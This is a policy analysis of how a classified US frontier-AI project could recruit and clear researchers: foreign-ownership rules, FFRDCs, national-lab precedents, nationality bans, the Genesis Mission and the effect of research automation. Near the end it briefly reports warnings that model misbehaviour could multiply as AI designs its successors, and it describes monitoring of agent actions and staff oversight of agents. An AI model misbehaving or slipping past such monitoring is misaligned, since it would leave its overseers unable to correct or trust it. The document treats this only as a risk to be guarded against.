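Before a company can get a facility clearance, officials check it for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company with a FOCI problem is ineligible until it has put effective safeguards in place, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Besides foreign shareholdings, a major foreign contract or foreign debt can also count, as a lawyer at Holland & Knight (2024) explained.

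The remedy depends mainly on how much power the investor has. The table is based on 2023 slides from the defense industry association NDIA and older guidance in the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*.

| Investor's position | Usual remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The company formally shuts the investor out of classified work |
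| Minority stake with a board seat | Security control agreement | Cleared US citizens join the board as outside directors |
| Majority stake or effective control | Special security agreement | Outside directors outnumber the investor's, and the company's access to secrets is limited |
| Majority stake or effective control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens exercise most of the owner's rights |

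The access limits in the third row would matter most to a frontier project. A company under a special security agreement normally needs an extra government finding before it can access Top Secret, SCI or special access material, and a classified AI program would produce that kind of material.

Gulf funds have invested in most of the independent frontier companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has bought shares in Anthropic and xAI. In 2024 another Abu Dhabi fund bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, reportedly without voting rights. Stakes like these would probably require at most a board resolution to satisfy the foreign-ownership rules for security clearances. SpaceX held classified contracts before it took over xAI, and there is no public sign that xAI's Gulf investors have put those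 contracts at risk.

Commercial ties could be harder to resolve than foreign shareholdings. A company that depended on a Gulf government for data centers or much of its revenue might have to show that the government couldn't use the relationship to gain access to the company's secrets. The current rule on the eCFR website lets officials respond to such influence by giving independent directors specific security duties or requiring a special committee of executives. Foreign investment would therefore probably delay approval and increase monitoring of employees who deal with the investor, but not prevent a clearance.

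A company can also put its classified work in a subsidiary, as Google did when it created Google Public Sector in 2022. The subsidiary's staff can hold clearances while most of the parent company works as before. This suits cleared support, but for a classified company lab, the people who train the models would have to move into the subsidiary, and their uncleared colleagues couldn't join them.

### Federally funded centers

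Agencies sponsor FFRDCs for long-term research that their own staff and ordinary contractors can't do as well. A center can see sensitive government and company information that a normal contractor can't. In return, it must stay independent, avoid conflicts of interest and generally not compete with companies for federal contracts. The agreement with the sponsor lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review.

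The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit, runs a center for the National Security Agency that has employed mathematicians on codebreaking since the late 1950s. It is probably the closest precedent for recruiting theoretical researchers into secret work in peacetime. Staff must be U.S. citizens with high-level clearances. The center opened its first office in Princeton, close to the academics it wanted to recruit. When the geometer Jim Simons joined in 1964, he could spend half his time on his own mathematics, and the job paid much better than teaching.

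James Simons lost his codebreaking job at the Institute for Defense Analyses in 1968 after he publicly opposed the Vietnam War, contradicting the institute's president, a retired general. He later founded one of the most profitable hedge funds in history. AI researchers who sign open letters might face similar trouble at a center that depends on one sponsor. They also have far better-paid alternatives than most mathematicians had in the 1960s.

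Staff at federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are not on the federal pay scale, but the limit on how much of their pay the government will reimburse still applies, and nonprofits that run the centers cannot offer shares. Congress also limits how much technical work the Pentagon can buy from its FFRDCs, and in recent years the limit has been around 6,000 staff-years annually. A new center with 300 researchers would use about 5 percent of that.

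An existing federally funded center already has its facility clearance and secured rooms, so a new recruit waits only for a personal clearance. Creating a center takes longer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in April 2013 that it planned to sponsor one for cybersecurity and awarded the contract 17 months later.

An FFRDC's independence makes it useful for judging AI companies' models. A few dozen cleared researchers could test a model on classified material, or compare it with intelligence on a foreign one, without working for its maker or a rival. Most would probably have to sell any shares they held in AI companies first, which makes FFRDCs unattractive to shareholders. An FFRDC would be a bad fit for training a frontier model, because it couldn't sell the model to recover the cost.

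### How the weapons laboratories recruited

Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear warheads, recruited for decades as parts of the University of California. The university kept running Los Alamos after World War II and opened Livermore in 1952, drawing young physicists from its Berkeley campus. Livermore's first director, Herbert York, was 30. Scientists at both laboratories were university employees with university pensions, and they could publish their unclassified research.

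Companies in which the University of California is a partner now run both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Press reports described a rise in retirements at Los Alamos before the new operator took over in 2006, as older employees tried to protect their pensions. A project can therefore lose staff when their employer changes, even if the work and location stay the same.

AT&T managed the third weapons laboratory, Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads. President Truman asked the company to take it over in 1949, and AT&T ran it without profit until 1993. The company sent managers from Bell Laboratories and hired large numbers of young engineers, many of whom studied for master's degrees at the laboratory's expense.

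A frontier company could manage a government AI site as AT&T managed Sandia, supplying managers and methods without owning the results. But AT&T had a regulated telephone monopoly and little to fear from Sandia. An AI company would be helping a project that competed with it for researchers and might train better models than the company's own.

The government also has more say over pay at the laboratories than at a company. The Energy Department reviews the laboratories' pay plans, and in December 2010 it froze salaries for two years for about 75,000 employees of the contractors that ran its sites, to match a freeze on federal pay. A politician could also freeze the pay of AI researchers on a government site.

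### Inside and outside the fence

The weapons laboratories do classified work in fenced areas and let uncleared staff work in open buildings nearby. Livermore and Sandia's California branch opened a joint campus for unclassified research in 2011. Livermore's fastest computer, El Capitan, does classified work, while Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same design, is open to uncleared scientists. Many researchers arrive on temporary contracts and do open research first, and citizens can apply for a Q clearance if they want to do weapons work. The laboratory gets to know them before it sponsors them, and they can do useful research while they wait for clearance.

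This division works because much of the physics and software is public, while weapon designs and test data are secret. In a frontier AI project, the secrets would include the training methods and the models. Uncleared colleagues could work only on older models, general software and some safety research. A few might accept that for the eight months an average clearance takes, but a non-citizen could wait years.

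A laboratory can also move equipment from unclassified to classified use. In January 2025 Los Alamos said it was transferring its Venado supercomputer to a classified network to run OpenAI's models, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Any uncleared scientist who had been using Venado would then have needed another machine.

### Chinese scientists and the national laboratories

The national laboratories are among the few places where the government already employs many foreign scientists near secret work. In fiscal 2023 they gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee figure reported in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The count includes visitors and people who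 only log in remotely.

More recent counts cover only Chinese nationals. In fiscal 2025 the laboratories had 2,100 Chinese employees, 1,300 long-term Chinese researchers and about 1,900 short-term Chinese visitors, according to Energy Department figures in the June letter from the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026). Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. These figures cover all 17 laboratories, most of which do little or no weapons work, and they don't show how many people were near anything sensitive.

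On January 13, 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republicans asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to end this access altogether (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They wrote that about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had received approval in fiscal 2024, and that these nationals endangered the Genesis Mission, the government's program for AI in science. The senators rejected better vetting as a remedy because, they said, the department's counterintelligence office couldn't keep up with the numbers, China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and Beijing can compel scientists who don't work for it.

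The senators' arguments would apply equally to Chinese researchers at AI companies. If the senators are right, no company vetting would make it safe to employ these researchers on frontier models. Their letter cites no case of a scientist stealing AI research from a laboratory.

Wright doesn't appear to have adopted the ban. In June, Cotton and Lee complained that the department had not substantially reduced access.

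A narrower ban, part of the annual defense act passed in December 2024, had already taken effect on April 15, 2025. It bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It exempts permanent residents and people who are also US citizens, and the energy secretary can waive it case by case. Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* that Congress left out a proposal by Marco Rubio, then a senator, to cover all 17 national laboratories. According to Thomas, the Energy Department had warned that a ban that broad would have "a significant impact".

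Los Alamos National Laboratory withdrew access it had already approved for citizens of the four countries because of the law, according to its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, a notice to scientists who use its neutron research center. They can still be listed on a research proposal if others on the team are eligible, but they can't visit the site or connect to its computers. If the government hosted an AI project at one of these three laboratories, Chinese researchers on temporary visas would probably lose access to the unclassified part as well. Oak Ridge or Argonne, which the law doesn't cover, could still employ them on open work.

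The GATE Act would remove that option. The House version, which Representative Pat Harrigan introduced in August 2026, adds Cuba to the four countries and covers all 17 laboratories. It would cancel access already granted, though the energy secretary could make exceptions and report each one to Congress within 30 days. The Free Beacon, a conservative news site, expected broad support from both parties. But the Senate version is still stuck in committee, and Democrats won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's best chance is probably as part of a defense act, which is how the 2024 rule became law.

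### What the Genesis Mission has built

The Genesis Mission shows what AI companies have been willing to do for the national laboratories so far. President Trump started it by executive order in November 2025, and the Energy Department leads it. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, around 15 agencies have since committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and other help.

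Four of the five frontier companies, all but Meta, are among the 24 partners listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. The companies mostly supply finished models and advice. Anthropic provides AI tools and technical expertise under a multi-year partnership, while Oracle's agreement is non-binding, as ExecutiveGov reports. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes AI agents built on the best American companies' models, which the team also adapts for the department's use. Reflection AI, a start-up that makes open models, has a closer arrangement. It will supply models that the laboratories can customize and will also use the department's computers, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

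Scientists at laboratories and universities do most of the Genesis Mission's work. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. The projects include simulating a fusion device, extracting rare earths and designing rugged microchips. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects. The work does not require frontier researchers to change employers, and there is no sign that many have.

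Nobody appears to have published how much of the program is classified. Seven of its 26 official challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American, but work on those subjects can be unclassified. The share of classified projects is probably small, since universities lead 60 percent of the awards and few universities do classified research on campus.

The secret part could still grow. A Department of Energy fact sheet describes a computing platform meant to work in "open, restricted, and classified environments". The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories for the department, asked companies for ideas on developing AI in classified settings and on building "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. Responses were due in January 2026. Training such models at a weapons laboratory would be a small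 step toward a government project, and the NNSA would need staff who understood frontier methods.

Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that the available funding limits the mission's impact. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work, roughly two-fifths of what Jeff Dean's start-up raised in its first round.

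### Matching the employer to the work

Support work by cleared staff already fits the contractor model, and the government has no obvious reason to change that. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) would suit a small group that tests the companies' models or checks foreign claims about AI against intelligence.

A classified company lab would also use the contractor model, on a much larger scale than cleared support. Researchers would keep their employer and shares, which would probably persuade more of them to stay than any government site could. The company would have to get its premises approved for classified work and separate its classified code and computers from the rest, and it could end up with two unequal groups of staff, cleared and uncleared.

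A government project would need computers, guarded land and room for uncleared staff, so a national laboratory is the natural choice. The best option might be for a frontier company to manage a new site, as AT&T managed Sandia, with the authority to pay more than the laboratories do now. The site would need an open campus, preferably outside the three weapons laboratories so that more foreign researchers could work there.

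The citizenship rule and a researcher's chance of passing vetting are the same at all of these employers. In the staffing formula, the choice of employer mainly affects w, the share of cleared researchers who accept. If 60 percent of 1,000 researchers were eligible and 90 percent of those passed vetting, 540 would be cleared. A contractor that persuaded 60 percent of them to join would have 324 people. A laboratory that persuaded 30 percent, because it offered no stock and required a move to New Mexico, would have 162.

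The wait for individual clearances would also be about the same. In the meantime, recruits can do open research at a laboratory or work on unclassified products at a company, but they can't work on the secret model.

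## Whether automated research reduces the number of people needed

A project that needed fewer researchers could manage with a low acceptance rate. In June 2026 Andrew Curran, an online AI commentator, argued that once automated researchers match human ones, the government could run the AI laboratories without their present staff. This would address Tyler Cowen's doubt that officials could run the companies after nationalizing them. Most vetting problems would also disappear, since software has no relatives abroad and no shares to sell.

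Someone in the same exchange objected that this would also remove the employees who could resist or report bad decisions. How soon either point matters depends on research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI researchers.

### How much more each researcher would have to do

In the earlier staffing example, a project wanted 1,000 researchers and got 270. To do the work of 1,000, each of them would have to produce about 3.7 times as much:

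1,000 ÷ 270 ≈ 3.7

To do the work of 1,000 people, 405 researchers would have to be 2.5 times as productive, and 135 would have to be 7.4 times as productive. With 270 researchers, AI would have to take over 73 percent of the hours that 1,000 people would have worked, and more if the 270 spent any time supervising it.

To reduce the number of researchers a project needs, AI also has to speed up work by more than it already does at companies. A company with 1,000 researchers today also runs thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little help. A project with 270 researchers and the same number of agents per person would do only 27 percent of that company's work. Most published speed-ups compare work with AI to work without it, so they would apply in full only if the project's target of 1,000 researchers dated from before researchers used agents.

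### What the companies and METR have measured

Four estimates from 2026 can be compared with 3.7. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a poll of the company's staff. Anthropic gave a more cautious figure in its August Risk Report, summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a survey of the company's researchers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's confidential research and published its findings in November.

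| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff poll, March | Each person's output with and without AI | About 4 times |
| Anthropic Risk Report, August | Speed of research with and without AI | Less than 2 times |
| OpenAI survey, November | Colleagues a team would give up to keep its agents | 40%, or about 1.7 times |
| METR, November | Speed of improvement in Anthropic's models, before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times |

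Only the staff poll gives a figure above 3.7, and it is the weakest evidence of the four. Its 130 respondents estimated their own output, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

OpenAI asked researchers what share of their team they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team of ten would give up four people, then six researchers with agents are worth about ten without, so each researcher with agents is worth about 1.7 without. The trade was hypothetical, and people may answer such questions carelessly. But the answers are useful here because they estimate how many missing researchers a project could make up for with AI.

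METR's estimate comes from outside the companies, though METR relied on Anthropic for access. METR thinks AI may account for about 80 percent of the acceleration but calls that number uncertain, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so even the top of the range is below 3.7. However, output per person can rise more than the company's speed does if researchers produce more ideas than their computers can test.

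Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work people still do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and none of the work reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records.

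If the work that Claude led took no human time, people could spend all their time on the other 74 percent and do about 1.35 times as much work overall (1 ÷ 0.74). Time spent supervising Claude lowers that figure, and Claude's help with the rest of the work raises it.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. By October the company estimated that agents succeeded on their own in 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent in March, and in 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23 percent. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 percent)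 than at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25 percent). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would explain part of the improvement (Infobae, 2026).

According to the September report, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, 270 people and their agents would amount to 1,107 workers, which would seem to settle the question in Curran's favor. To reach 1,000, each agent-day would have to be worth 87 percent of a person's day.

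### A test by outsiders

Agents have done less well on a whole research project than the companies' figures for separate tasks might suggest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which frontier models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains. These early results cover one technique, and a company might get more from the same models with better tools. They still suggest that agents couldn't yet replace the people who come up with new methods.

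### Whether the gains will keep growing

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much AI would have to speed up its own development for progress to accelerate without more researchers or computers. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, and they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They therefore think AI is below the threshold, but that the effect is growing.

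A project could break even without reaching that threshold. If each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, productivity would reach 3.7 times its present level after about 15 points. Epoch AI puts recent gains at about 14 points a year, so that would take a little over a year. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of how much faster they work.

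Cunningham and colleagues also say the gains could stop if some kinds of research still need people, or if researchers run out of computing power or good data. Running more agents would then add little.

The dependence on computers also means that losing people may do less damage than the simple calculation suggests. An older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose that research effort depends on staff in the same proportion. A project with 27 percent of the people and all of the computers would then have:

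0.27^(1/3) ≈ 0.65

It would lose about 35 percent of its research effort instead of 73 percent. But the formula assumes that computers can easily make up for missing people, and Cunningham and colleagues say the one study that tried to measure this was inconclusive. The assumption is also doubtful when only one person understands a piece of code.

### Which people are hardest to replace

Automation seems likely to reduce companies' need for junior researchers first. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. As a small test, Anthropic asks each new model to make the same piece of training code run faster. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times faster, and by April Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster on average.

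AI is much weaker at judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a project in an unhelpful direction and asked models for the next step without telling them the outcome. Another copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. Current models might therefore improve on a mediocre researcher's decisions but would rarely improve on a very good one's.

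The researchers who design OpenAI's base models credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

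This unevenness matters because a project has to recruit both kinds of people. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 researchers are senior people who choose directions and judge results, and the other 800 carry out the work. If the project gets 27 percent of each group, it has 54 senior researchers and 216 others. Agents might do the work of the 584 missing from the 800, but each of the 54 would have to direct 3.7 times as much research as before. Senior researchers are also the richest and have the most job offers. If they accepted half as often, the project would have 27 of them, and each would have to direct 7.4 times as much as before.

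Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A project that inherited a frontier company's methods could probably keep making progress this way for some time with few original thinkers.

Agents may also reduce the need for veteran staff by helping newcomers learn a company's internal systems. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where colleagues help them with those systems, and one team has stopped holding them. jhallard argues against nationalization partly on the grounds that some knowledge exists only in researchers' heads, but a newcomer can apparently get some of it from an agent. A defense contractor's engineer with a security clearance might therefore learn a frontier company's systems faster than they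 could have two years ago. But one Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I don't understand why," and a project would still want veterans on those days.

Supervising agents creates additional work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Its software checks every action, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the most serious to people. Staff also review the code that Claude writes, and this has become a bottleneck. At OpenAI, recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September, and it grew faster after the attack on Hugging Face in July. A classified project would also have to get security clearances for the people who do these jobs.

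### Agents behind a security fence

Security restrictions could also reduce what a project gets from its agents. On August 7, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing for models of that class fell by 59 percent in the type of training OpenAI analyzed, while computing for other models rose by 17 percent, as researchers switched to models that were easier to use. One week is weak evidence about the long run, because teams adapt. But if a project classified all its models, researchers would have no easier ones to switch to.

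Heavy use of agents is also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If all 270 researchers needed the higher amount to make up for missing colleagues, a working year of 250 days would cost about $1.55 billion, more than three times what a Senate draft would give the Genesis Mission. A government that owned the models would pay less than list price but would have to supply the chips.

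### What people outside the project would gain

The same tools would help the 730 researchers who didn't join. If everyone had equally good AI, the outsiders would do 2.7 times as much work as the 270 inside (730 ÷ 270). To match their output, the project would need AI that helped its staff 2.7 times as much as the public models helped everyone else. It might have such AI if it kept the best models secret and took most of the chips.

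Automation also makes it easier for researchers to leave. Anthropic says that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one, so a start-up like Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, with 43 staff, is a more serious alternative than its size suggests. Researchers who once needed a large company to do interesting work may now need only a few colleagues and a lot of computing power. Fewer would then accept classified work, though the project would also need fewer of them.

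Automated research would help foreign companies too. A Chinese company with 1,000 researchers and good agents would have the same advantage over the project as before, unless American agents were much better.

Anthropic expects that if AI could do all the research, the speed of progress would depend only on computing power. The government would then gain more from its power to allocate chips than from recruiting anyone. Curran's claim is most convincing in that case, but neither the government nor a rival would need a classified workforce of any size if it had the models and the chips.

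### Fewer people to object

This year's events support the objection to Curran. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies eventually signed the July letter asking for the means to slow automated research, according to the Institute for Progress. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace, though employees' warnings were only one of the pressures on them.

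Google's staff stopped a military contract in 2018 but failed to stop one in 2026. Employees have influence partly because they are hard to replace, so automation would weaken that influence even if nobody lost a job.

People who worry about espionage would welcome a smaller staff, because any researcher might leak a training method. A project with 50 people would be much easier to vet and watch than one with 1,000. It would also be less likely to include anyone willing to report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees, which can act only on what they learn.

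Reporting rules could replace some of this. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills that Fist and colleagues review, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This would let officials see what a private company is doing, but in a government project, officials would be reporting to other officials in the same administration.

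Curran's argument also assumes that the agents would do what officials asked. Anthropic warns that rare cases of misbehavior in today's models could multiply as models design their successors and people understand the models less. To guard against this, a project could keep more staff than its research required and give them access to the agents' records. But it would have to clear those extra people and persuade them to join, which is the difficulty that automation was supposed to remove.

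### Clearing people while the systems change

The government takes about eight months on average to clear a contractor's employee for Top Secret work. From March to October 2026, a roughly equal period, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. Officials deciding how many researchers to sponsor are therefore guessing what AI will be able to do when the clearances are granted.

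Suppose a project sponsors its researchers for clearances on January 1, 2027, and most receive them around September. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If OpenAI meets that date, the project would have had most of its staff for about six months. OpenAI met its September 2026 target for an automated research intern, according to its own measurements.

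Some signs suggest the date is realistic. METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles to faster progress over the next year. The anonymous blogger The Random Archivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's safety rules, that level is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. With one assistant each, 270 researchers would do the work of 540 people. But METR also said that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the essential stages of training.

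This uncertainty is a reason to sponsor more people for clearances than the project expects to need. An unused clearance does little harm, but replacing a missing researcher would normally take months. However, sponsoring people early also gives them time to leave.

jhallard would rather wait until fewer people matter. That would also let officials give a small group priority, or exceptions like the one Groves made for Oppenheimer. But a project that needed only 15 people would need every one of them, and each could set conditions for joining, as Bacher and Rabi did at Los Alamos.
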